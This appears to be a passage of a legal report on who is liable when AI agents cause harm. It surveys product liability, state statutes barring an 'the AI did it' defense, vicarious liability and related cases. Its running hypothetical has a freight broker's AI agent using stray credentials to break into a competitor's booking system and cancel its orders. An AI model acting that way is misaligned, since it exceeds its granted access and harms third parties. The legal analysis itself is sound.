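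A person who intentionally interferes with a competitor's contracts or computers usually does have to pay for financial loss, but here no human intended the interference. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims of hacking to sue, but it generally requires intentional access and expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. The rival therefore has a weaker claim when software unexpectedly cancels the orders than it would if a clerk at the brokerage had cancelled them on purpose.

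### Is an AI agent a product?

Product liability could help because the rival would not have to prove that anyone was careless in the usual sense. It covers the developer and other sellers of the product, but generally not the broker, who only used it. The rival never bought anything from the developer, but bystanders can often sue.

A product liability claim works only if the agent is a product. The standard American summary of the law, as *Operational Agency* quotes it, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Software is not tangible, but the summary extends the rules to other things that people distribute and use in similar ways.

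The leading decision so far is *Garcia*, the Florida case over harm from a chatbot. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss some of the claims, letting strict liability and negligence theories go forward, according to the National Law Review. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that the Character.AI app may be a product, not just a service or a form of expression. The ruling is preliminary and comes from one trial judge, and no appeals court will review it because Character.AI settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026).

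OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. It has told a federal court so in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. In February, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together at least nine suits against the company without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. Those claims were still pending on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. In another procedural ruling, a federal judge refused in April to pause a related wrongful-death suit, the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

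Idaho's exclusion statute has not discouraged the state from suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Idaho's attorney general was one of eight who filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October. All eight named the company as the defendant, and presumably would have done so without any law on AI personhood.

Chatbot cases also raise a First Amendment defense that matters less for agents. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source. Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, regards this argument as the most straightforward route to AI personhood in practice, because a company could claim its own speech rights for whatever its model writes. The developer in the freight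 case has a weaker version of this defense, because cancelling a competitor's freight orders is hard to describe as expression.

Even if the agent is a product, the rival must show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. This category fits AI badly because every copy of a model is normally the same. A claim over a missing warning is more promising if the developer knew, but did not tell customers, that its agents picked up stray credentials. Most of these cases will concern design defects.

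American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family in *Raine*, one of the California suits, relies on this test. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The rival might argue that the agent should have been designed to stop and ask before using a credential outside its instructions. The developer would reply that constant interruptions would make the agent useless, and that no known training method eliminates such errors.

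That argument closely resembles the one about reasonable precautions. Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle, but a plaintiff who challenges the design of an AI agent still has to show that the developer could have designed it better at an acceptable cost. The economic loss rule usually applies too, so the rival again has to persuade a court that its booking records are property.

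### The new European rules

American courts are still debating whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats an AI system's developer as its manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

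A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability of the product to keep learning after its release, so a developer can be responsible for later changes in its behavior. Courts can also help claimants by ordering a company to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can then try to disprove it.

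This would greatly help someone injured by a household robot, but not the freight broker's rival. Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. A company that loses $2 million in cancelled orders cannot claim, because it is not a human being and the directive does not cover that kind of loss.

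The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped claimants more than its companion, the revised Product Liability Directive. It covered fault-based claims. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business suing over purely economic loss therefore has to rely on national fault law, which varies considerably in its treatment of such loss.

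### "The AI did it"

The best-known example of a defendant blaming the machine comes from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveler could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Moffatt relied on this answer, bought two flights, and applied within days. The airline refused because a linked page on its site ruled out requests made after travel.

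In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

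The phrase was the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's argument, not the airline's own words, and the airline never explained its reasoning. The California senators' briefing nevertheless presents it as something Air Canada said. The best-known case of a company blaming its AI is therefore weaker evidence that companies use this tactic than its prominence suggests. The briefing found no example of such a defense succeeding.

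*Moffatt* shows that an adjudicator can reject the defense without an exclusion statute, but it was an easy case in other ways. Moffatt was a customer who relied on what the airline's own website said. That relationship created the duty of care and is also why Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss. The freight broker's rival has no such relationship with the broker. *Moffatt* is also a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts.

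California has since barred the defense by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through Assembly Bill 316 and in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section does not mention personhood.

Under California's statute, a broker cannot argue that it owes nothing because its AI agent acted by itself. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended it in September 2025, and the final version preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other "person or entity". The broker can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The two arguments rest on almost the same facts, so the statute's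 effect depends on where courts draw the line between them, which the text leaves unclear.

The statute should at least stop a broker from arguing that the agent was an independent actor whose choice broke the chain of causation. It should also stop the broker from arguing that the agent is another "entity" that shares the fault, although California has no exclusion statute to settle the point. The second argument would help the broker little in the freight case, because California holds each liable defendant responsible for all of a plaintiff's economic damages.

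Other legislators have copied the idea. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.855* (2026), a bill from Representative Harvey, has almost the same ban and preserves nearly all the same evidence. In Congress, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have pushed to hold the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable, partly because of attacks by rogue agents.

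California's AB 316 prevents blame-shifting better than a statute that only denies AI agents personhood. It bars the defense a defendant would raise, that the AI autonomously caused the harm, without changing the agent's legal status. Like a denial of personhood, however, it creates no new ground of liability, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence or a defect.

### Ohio's liability clauses

Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further, providing in section 1357.06 that any "direct or indirect harm" from an AI system, even through misuse, "is the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". Taken alone, this reads like strict liability, under which the broker would pay for harm caused by the agent it employed even if it had taken care. The words "direct or indirect harm" might even cover purely economic loss, which would remove the rival's biggest obstacle.

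The rest of the bill is hard to reconcile with that reading. Section 1357.07 requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control" and provides that inadequate safeguards against "foreseeable risk" may constitute negligence. If owners already had to pay for all harm regardless of fault, this rule would add almost nothing to a victim's claim. The bill also uses different wording for developers, who "may be held liable" for defects, than for owners and users, who bear "responsibility" for harm. A defense lawyer would argue that the drafters chose the weaker word, "responsibility", on purpose.

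Section 1357.10 makes most sense as a compromise between strict liability and ordinary negligence that reverses the burden of proof, so that the broker must show that it was careful. Under it, labels such as "aligned" or "ethically trained" do not by themselves excuse anyone, and owners "remain responsible for demonstrating adequate safety features". Adequate safety features would be irrelevant under strict liability, and under ordinary negligence the victim would have to prove that the features were inadequate.

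The legislature's own staff did not resolve whether liability requires fault. The opening summary of Strohacker's analysis says the bill "holds users of AI systems liable for harm" and does not mention fault. The detailed discussion returns to the word "responsibility" and treats poor oversight as a possible ground for negligence.

The definitions add to the confusion by treating the developer as an "owner," meaning anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. Yet a separate clause makes developers liable only for defects, and protects them from paying for a user's misuse unless they were negligent or the design was defective. A court would probably avoid the conflict by holding that a developer did not "direct or employ" the agent, but that conclusion is less obvious when the agent runs on the developer's servers.

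Ehrett supports the bill's general aim but objects that it doesn't define terms such as "proper oversight and control", and that its definition of AI would cover computing "from calculators on up". That breadth is a strong reason to doubt the strict reading, because legislators who wanted every business to pay for every spreadsheet error, even when the business had been careful, would probably have said so more clearly. Courts are likely to treat the clauses as negligence with a few additions, and the most valuable addition is the possible shift in the burden of proof. As drafted, the bill would give the rival a better argument than it has now, but courts would need several years of litigation to settle what that argument is.

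### Judging the machine, charging the people

Ayres and Balkin offer a cleaner approach, which starts from a worry about rules that depend on a state of mind. AI programs do not have intentions the way people do, so a business might escape those rules by replacing its employees with software, as the broker might by using an agent instead of a clerk.

Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards, which assess conduct without regard to the actor's state of mind. Negligence already works this way, since a person who behaves unreasonably is liable even if they meant well. Where a rule requires intention, Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design and use the program would then be responsible for the result. Their principle is that nobody should get "a reduced duty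 of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

The usual reason for considering a defendant's state of mind is to protect human freedom. The US Supreme Court, for example, requires prosecutors to prove what a speaker understood before punishing threats, partly so that other people will not be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. This is persuasive about the program but less so about its operator, who does have liberty at stake and, under this approach, might have to pay as if they had intended something they never thought of. That seems fair as compensation but would be much harder to defend as punishment.

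In the freight case, a presumed intention could make the cancellations deliberate interference, for which the rival could normally recover purely economic loss. The rival would still need a rule that attributes the agent's presumed intention to the broker. Neither step requires the agent to be a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar view in *The Phantom Agent*. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and conclude that attributing the conduct to people serves the practical purposes that AI personhood is supposed to serve.

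However, a badly drafted exclusion could hinder these suits. A broker could cite the Ohio bill's declaration that AI systems are nonsentient "for all purposes" to argue against a presumption that its agent intended anything. A judge ought to reply that a legal presumption is not a finding about consciousness, but the clause's wording gives the defense some support.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052*, a February 2026 bill, comes closest to putting these ideas into law. It would make a developer liable, even if it had been careful, when its AI system does something that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if a sane adult had done it. The developer would be liable only if the user neither intended the conduct nor caused it through negligence, and the same goes for any company that modified the system. Courts would presume that the system had the same state of mind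 as a person acting that way, and a developer could not argue that AI has no mental states.

This solves the problem that the Hand formula exposed. The rival can sue the broker for carelessness. If the broker took every reasonable precaution, the developer pays, because a human who used someone else's credentials to cancel a competitor's orders would have committed a wrong. The rival should sue both together, since it cannot know in advance whether a jury will find the broker careless. It would also have to show that lost business is one of the "injuries" the bill covers, a term the bill does not define.

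The Rhode Island bill contains a seriously flawed defense, which frees a developer from all liability, including under existing law, if its system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Suppose a driving system can react ten times faster than a person, but a known, easily fixed fault slows it to human speed and the car hits someone. The victim could argue under present law that the design was defective, but the bill would let the developer escape liability by showing that a human driver would have done no better. A human benchmark is a useful minimum, but it should not be a complete defense for a machine that could easily have been safer.

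### The keeper of a dangerous animal

Legislators who want strict liability for autonomous things have an old model in the law on animals. An animal moves by itself, does things that nobody chose, and cannot be sued. *Operational Agency* notes that a victim sues the animal's owner or keeper instead. Alexander and colleagues list strict liability for owned animals among the standard ways the law traces harm by an object back to a person.

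The American rules vary with the animal. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries that tigers typically cause, even if the cage was excellent. Traditionally, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that this particular dog is dangerous, though many states have dropped that condition for bites. The owner of cattle is generally liable for damage they do when they stray onto a neighbor's land. Straying cattle are the closest match to the freight case, in which the broker's agent entered a system it should not have entered and did damage there.

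These rules are compatible with exclusion statutes. Utah forbids its courts to recognize animals as persons, and it makes dog owners liable for injuries their dogs cause, without proof that the dog was known to be vicious. Utah could pass a similar liability law for AI agents without amending its exclusion statute.

The traditional rule for dogs, which is based on known dangerous tendencies, would also work differently for software. When one copy of a model misuses a credential, the incident is evidence about every copy, whereas a bite is evidence only about the dog that bit. Once the incident becomes public, all the model's operators have reason to know of the danger. The rule would therefore approach full strict liability quite quickly for any widely used agent with a bad record. A new model might be treated as having no record, which would give developers a perverse incentive to change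 version numbers.

Ehrett prefers to treat AI as a tool, partly because comparing it to an animal concedes that it has some independent agency. This hardly matters for liability, since the animal rule has never depended on respect for the animal's choices. A better objection is that strict liability is meant for unusual dangers. Keeping a tiger is unusual, and society loses little if a rule discourages it. But using software to find cheap freight is ordinary and useful, and a small business might give it up if it had to insure against everything an agent could conceivably do. A legislature could answer this objection by limiting the rule to agents that can act on other people's systems or spend money without approval.

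Legislators would also have to decide who the keeper is. A dog's keeper is usually the person holding the leash, but an AI agent's keeper could be the broker or the developer. The broker chose to use the agent, gave it the task and hoped to profit from it. The developer trained it, may run it on its own servers and can switch it off. Ayres and Balkin want liability to influence even the choice to use AI, which is a reason to include the broker. However, the broker can do little about the model's underlying tendencies, and only the developer can correct them in every copy at once. A statute could make both liable to the victim and let them divide the cost by contract, so the victim would not have to prove which of them was at fault.

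## Agency law and vicarious liability when the agent is not a person

An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however well it trained and supervised them. This rule, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the superior answer"), is the most familiar kind of vicarious liability. If a human clerk had broken into the booking system in the freight case, the rival would probably sue the broker under this rule without trying to prove that the broker was careless. The rule may not apply when software does the same thing.

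### How an employer comes to owe for an employee's wrong

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Under its rule, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or trespass) that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment". The victim has to show that the wrongdoer was an employee, committed a tort, and did so as part of the job.

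Employment is a form of agency. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the Restatement's definition of agency, in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Paying someone does not by itself create this relationship. In a libel case DeMott describes, a company that had given $8,000 to the operator of a website was not vicariously liable for what the operator published, because the sponsorship gave the company no right to control the content.

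An agency relationship does not always make the principal liable for the agent's torts. A business is generally not liable for the torts of an independent contractor, such as an outside plumber who decides how to do the job. Whether the principal chose the agent also matters. American courts generally do not hold a shipowner personally liable for the mistakes of a pilot whom the law requires the owner to take aboard.

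The scope of employment covers more than what the employer ordered. A delivery driver who speeds to finish a route is acting within it, even if the employer has forbidden speeding. A driver who takes the van to the beach is on what lawyers call a "frolic", and the employer is not liable. Under the Restatement, the test is whether the employee meant, at least in part, to serve the employer. Some courts go further. In 1968 a federal appeals court held the US government liable after a drunken sailor, returning to a Coast Guard ship at night, opened the valves of the drydock where it lay. The sailor was serving nobody's purpose, but the judges thought damage of this kind was a characteristic risk of running a ship with a crew.

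If a clerk found a stray password and used it to cancel the rival's orders and free up cheap trucks, the clerk would be trying to serve the broker, so the act would probably fall within the scope of employment. Because the interference would be deliberate, the rule against recovering purely economic loss would not bar the rival's claim. The broker would owe $2 million however good its security training was.

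### Why software breaks the chain

Under the Restatement, both the principal and the agent must be persons, a requirement that concerns legal status rather than ability. DeMott notes that a minor can act as an agent and commit an adult principal to a contract that the minor is too young to make. A program does not qualify, however well it negotiates, because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. The Restatement treats it as an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it, and DeMott compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

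Even if a court ignored that definition, a second problem would remain, because vicarious liability holds one party liable for another's tort. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and a thing owes no duties, so an AI agent that cancels a competitor's orders has committed no tort for which the broker could be vicariously liable.

The exclusion statutes confirm this position, which the Restatement took in 2006, sixteen years before Idaho's law. The Restatement is not legislation, so a judge in a state without an exclusion statute is free to depart from it. Even a Utah judge may have some room to do so. Utah forbids its courts to recognise an AI system's rights and obligations, but a ruling that the broker must pay as if a clerk had done the damage puts an obligation on the broker alone. The rival's lawyer would have to persuade the judge that this is a new rule about employers, while the broker's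 lawyer would argue that it treats the AI system as a person.

### Whose act is a tool's act?

If the AI agent is a tool, the rival may not need to rely on vicarious liability, because the agent's acts may simply be the broker's own. A federal court in California reasoned this way about software in 2000, when it ordered Bidder's Edge, a company that compared prices across auction sites, to stop sending automated programs to search eBay's servers. The court found that the company was probably trespassing and did not need to decide whether the programs were employees. On the same reasoning, the freight broker itself entered the rival's system and cancelled the orders.

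But Bidder's Edge had aimed its programs at eBay and continued after eBay objected, whereas the broker gave its AI agent only the general goal of finding cheap freight. Tools can also fail. When a carpenter drives a nail through a neighbor's water pipe, the damage is the carpenter's act. But if the hammer's head flies off because of an undetectable crack and breaks the neighbor's window, the carpenter has probably committed no tort.

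DeMott's account is compatible with both readings. DeMott writes that if a program malfunctions in a way its user did not anticipate, the consequences in agency law are "no different from those stemming from malfunctions by other instrumentalities". DeMott adds that such a program is not like an employee on a frolic, so the broker cannot avoid liability by arguing that its AI agent departed from its assigned task. This rules out one defense but does not establish liability. Someone whose instrument fails usually pays for the accident only if they were careless or if a rule of strict liability applies. Alexander and colleagues point out that when harm by an object cannot be legally traced to any person, the law classes the event as an "act of god", and the victim bears the loss.

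The break-in may not have been a malfunction, because the AI agent was competently pursuing the broker's goal, though by means the broker did not want. The rival can argue that a business which buys a tool for its ability to choose its own methods has accepted the methods it chooses. That is a fair argument for making the broker pay, but it extends the idea of an intentional act well beyond its ordinary meaning. A judge who rejects it will apply negligence instead, and a broker that took every precaution worth its cost will owe nothing.

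So the same $2 million loss could be fully recoverable if a clerk caused it but not recoverable at all if software did. Ayres and Balkin fear that businesses will gain this advantage by replacing staff with AI. A clerk is also personally liable and so has reason to worry about being sued, a restraint the AI agent lacks. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have worked hard on getting software to do what its user wants and no more, but have neglected the outsiders who deal with it. An AI agent may harm the rival precisely because it does what the broker wants.

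### Ohio's section 1357.08

Section 1357.08 of Ohio's pending House Bill 469 would provide that an AI system cannot itself be liable for anything, and would void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable". The section plainly targets lawsuits that name an AI system as a defendant. It is less clear whether a broker could use it as a defense to a claim that relies on the AI system's conduct without naming the system as a defendant.

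A defense lawyer in Ohio would have good support for arguing that a company is not vicariously liable for the acts of its AI agent. The Ohio Supreme Court held in 2009 that a law firm is vicariously liable for malpractice only if one of its lawyers is liable. In 2022 it applied the same reasoning to a chiropractor's employer, after the patient had run out of time to sue the chiropractor. The lawyer could say the case for an AI agent's employer is even stronger, because the chiropractor could have been held liable before the deadline passed, while the agent never could.

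Other courts have been more generous to victims. In 1928 New York's highest court let a woman sue her husband's employer over the husband's careless driving, although the law then barred her from suing her husband. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the driving was still wrongful and that the protection from suit belonged only to the husband. An Ohio plaintiff could try to read section 1357.08 as a similar personal protection. The wording makes this difficult, because the section treats an AI system as incapable of bearing liability, rather than excusing it from a liability it would otherwise have.

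The section should not defeat the rival's other claims. A negligence claim rests on the broker's own carelessness. Section 1357.06 makes the owner or user responsible for "harm caused by an AI system's operation", and harm, unlike a tort, does not need a wrongdoer. A rival suing under the bill should therefore allege that the AI agent's operation caused harm and that the broker used the agent, rather than that the agent did wrong and the broker must answer for it.

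The sponsor's stated purpose supports this reading. In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), Representative Thad Claggett says courts should find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Legislators who wanted that result are unlikely to have meant section 1357.08 to protect the human. The word "void" may also help victims, because it could cancel a contract term under which a customer agrees that only the AI system is to blame. Meeker, the state's budget analyst, was more guarded, expecting the bill to clarify liability only "to some extent". Adding a sentence stating that nothing in section 1357.08 limits the liability of an owner, user or developer would remove most of the doubt.

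### Would personhood repair the chain?

If the AI agent were a legal person, it could owe the rival a duty and breach it, as respondeat superior requires. If it also counted as the broker's employee, the broker would have to pay despite having been careful. Supporters of personhood are right that this is an advantage over present law.

An AI agent treated as a person might be an independent contractor rather than an employee. Courts usually distinguish the two by who controls the details of the work, who supplies the skill and equipment, and whether the worker runs a separate business. The broker named a goal and left the method to the AI agent. The skill came from the developer's model, which may run on the developer's servers and serve thousands of other firms. On those facts, the AI agent looks more like a contractor than an employee. If a court agreed, the broker would generally not be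 liable under respondeat superior, and the rival would have a claim against an AI agent that owns nothing.

The rival could respond that the broker decided which systems the AI agent could access, and that the broker could also read its logs and stop it at any moment. Few employers have that much control over a clerk. Courts would have to decide whether the arrangement is more like employment or independent contracting. Both descriptions are sensible, and courts already struggle to choose between them for human drivers and couriers.

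Even if the AI agent counted as an employee, the broker could argue that it left its assigned task of finding cheap freight when it broke into a competitor's computers. Under the Restatement's test, a court would then have to decide whether the AI agent meant to serve the broker. It probably did if the cancellations freed up trucks that the broker then hired. The answer is much less clear if it cancelled the orders while figuring out how the booking system worked. Because the law treats software as an instrument, like a typewriter, the victim cannot point to the AI agent as a wrongdoer, but the broker cannot use the contractor and frolic defenses either.

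Brensing (2026) argues in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that holding developers, operators and owners responsible works while they have real, even if indirect, control. Once AI systems improve enough to set their own strategies, Brensing argues, these parties become responsible only formally, for decisions they did not make, and limited legal personhood fits better. Brensing also cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who accepts that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes too fast, independent and opaque to follow. Kolt would therefore require that a responsible human principal always remain identifiable.

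Speed and opacity weaken the parts of agency law that let a principal instruct and monitor an agent. They matter less to vicarious liability, which has never required the employer to understand the work. A hospital pays for the mistakes of the surgeons it employs even if none of its managers could judge the quality of an operation. It is liable because it set the work going and profited from it. Brensing's argument is strongest where no such business exists or can be found, but the freight broker is easy to find.

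### What contract law does already

American contract law addressed a version of this problem in 1999 without changing the legal status of software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program "used independently to initiate an action" or respond to messages without review by an individual. Section 14 allows such programs to form a contract with each other even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. DeMott points out that the act's definition of "person" does not cover electronic agents. The official commentary calls them machines and tools.

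Suppose the broker tells its AI agent to pay no more than $3,000 a load, and the AI agent agrees to pay a trucking company $4,000. If the agent were a human employee, the trucking company could rely on "apparent authority", which binds a principal whose own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. DeMott's example is a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals. The company had privately told the agent to promise payment only out of each recital's takings, but the agent promised ordinary fees. The company had to honor the promise because singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

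The doctrine has limits. DeMott also describes a railroad that sold scrap railcars for $115,757.36 to a man who emailed from another company's domain and whose check bounced. The court refused to make the company with that domain pay, because an email address alone does not show that its user has authority to buy railcars for the company. The trucking company has a simpler argument when it deals with software, because the offer came from the broker's own equipment and the broker chose to let that equipment make offers.

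Attribution gets harder when the result depends on what somebody knew. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a case in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The majority considered what the programmer who wrote the seller's software knew. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. But nobody at the brokerage or the developer wrote a rule about stray credentials, so there may be no person whose knowledge a court could examine. UETA's commentary predicts that electronic agents might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and invites courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

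These rules show that a legislature can attribute software's acts to its user in a few lines. But they cover only transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. The rival made no such agreement and did not rely on any appearance of authority, so neither section 14 nor apparent authority gives it a claim.

### Treating software as if it were an employee

The nearest equivalent for torts would be a rule that treats an AI agent as an employee solely to make its operator liable. The legal scholar Anat Lior proposed in 2020 that courts extend respondeat superior to AI by analogy and hold the people and companies in the principal's position strictly liable. Mihailis Diamantis, also a legal scholar, offered a more detailed version in 2023. Diamantis would count an algorithm as "employed" by a company that has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The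 company would then be liable for the algorithm's harmful conduct as if a human employee had done it.

The freight broker plainly meets both conditions. The developer may meet them too, because it controls how the model behaves and earns a fee whenever the broker uses the model. Courts have faced this problem when one business lends a worker to another, and have usually asked which business was directing the work at the time.

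A court would still have to decide what counts as a wrong by something that owes no duties. The practical solution, used in Rhode Island's bill, is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The freight agent's break-in easily meets that test.

Applying the employment rules unchanged would bring back the defenses that make legal personhood for AI agents risky. If an AI agent is treated just like an employee, its operator can argue that the agent was on a "frolic", meaning that it acted outside the scope of its employment. A legislature that applies these rules to AI agents should therefore provide that anything an agent does while pursuing a task from its operator is within the scope of that task.

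The main objection, as with strict liability for the keepers of animals, is cost. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether deployers should be strictly liable, but warns that they would need practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Insurers have long experience with losses caused by careless clerks and drivers, but very little with losses caused by AI agents. This inexperience is a reason to expect high premiums for some years, but a weaker reason to leave the loss with the rival, which knows even less about the broker's AI agent and has no control over it.

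### Looking in the software for human fault

*Operational Agency*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, proposes a less drastic change, in which courts would use an AI system's observable features as evidence of the human choices behind its conduct. Courts would treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then map the people, companies and AI systems involved on a causal graph and divide the blame among the people and companies.

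In the main illustration, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several smaller AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. None of the software can be sued. The user's request was lawful and too general to show that the user knew about the copying. Copyright law's own form of vicarious liability requires a "right and ability to supervise" the infringer, and the user could not realistically supervise agents that another program had created. The developer can answer that its product has many lawful uses. Both the user and the developer therefore have a plausible defense, even though the material was copied.

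In the freight case, a court using this method would examine the AI agent's instructions, its record of what it expected to happen, and whether anything stopped it from using unapproved credentials. The rival would demand largely the same records in a negligence suit anyway.

Using goal pursuit as a stand-in for intent is less convincing. If the AI agent pursued cheap freight by a method that nobody at the brokerage had imagined, its determination is evidence about the model but says very little about the broker's intent. Mukherjee and Chang's proposal also still depends on finding fault. It would help a victim who struggles to prove fault, but it would leave the rival with nothing if the broker and developer had both taken proper care. Under respondeat superior, the broker would have had to pay for the same wrong by a clerk, even if the broker had taken proper care.

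### Roman masters and the people they enslaved

Roman law shows that an agent's transactions can make someone else liable even when the agent has no legal personality. Enslaved people had none, yet many ran shops, lent money and managed farms. Their owners often gave them a fund to trade with, the *peculium*, which legally still belonged to the owner. *Operational Agency* explains that a creditor could sue the owner for the whole debt if the owner had ordered the transaction. If the debt arose from managing the fund, the owner was liable only up to the fund's value. On a debt of 300 coins and a fund of 100, the creditor could recover 300 in the first case and 100 in the second.

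Those actions concerned business dealings, so they are a poor guide to the freight case. For wrongs such as theft or property damage, Roman law gave the victim a noxal action against the owner, who had to pay the damages or hand over the enslaved person to the victim. Liability passed with the enslaved person to any new owner, so the victim could sue a later owner.

Roman jurists thus recognised a wrongful act by someone who was not a legal person and made another person answer for it, which is difficult under modern agency law. Their task was easier because enslaved people were human beings, whose intentions a court could judge in the ordinary way and whom the law could punish brutally. For software, a legislature has to define what counts as wrongdoing.

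Surrender would be useless today. If the broker could settle the claim by handing over its AI agent, the rival would receive only a copy of some software, and the broker would license another. Capping liability at the value of the fund is more appealing today, especially to operators, but it would limit the rival's recovery to whatever sum the broker had chosen to put at risk. A legislature can adopt the Roman technique of attribution without either limit.

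### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American case on AI and agency, the alleged agent is a software company, and its alleged principals are the employers who use its software to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, claiming that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday is undoubtedly a legal person, and nobody has asked the court to treat its software as anyone's agent.

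Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose, leaving the claims about unequal effects.

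Lin explained the need for the rule with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they lacked intent, and without agency liability the vendor would escape liability too. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

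The order treats delegating a function to an automated system the same as delegating it to a human, because the statutes do not distinguish between the two. It does distinguish software that takes part in a decision from software that an employer merely uses to carry one out. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent. Workday's tools allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. This distinction could matter well beyond hiring, because it increases a vendor's exposure to liability as its software exercises more judgment.

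In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on that of its customers. Lin disagreed, because under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision an agent of this kind is directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. Such a claim avoids the problem of the missing wrongdoer, since the wrong is the vendor's own. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an age-discrimination ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

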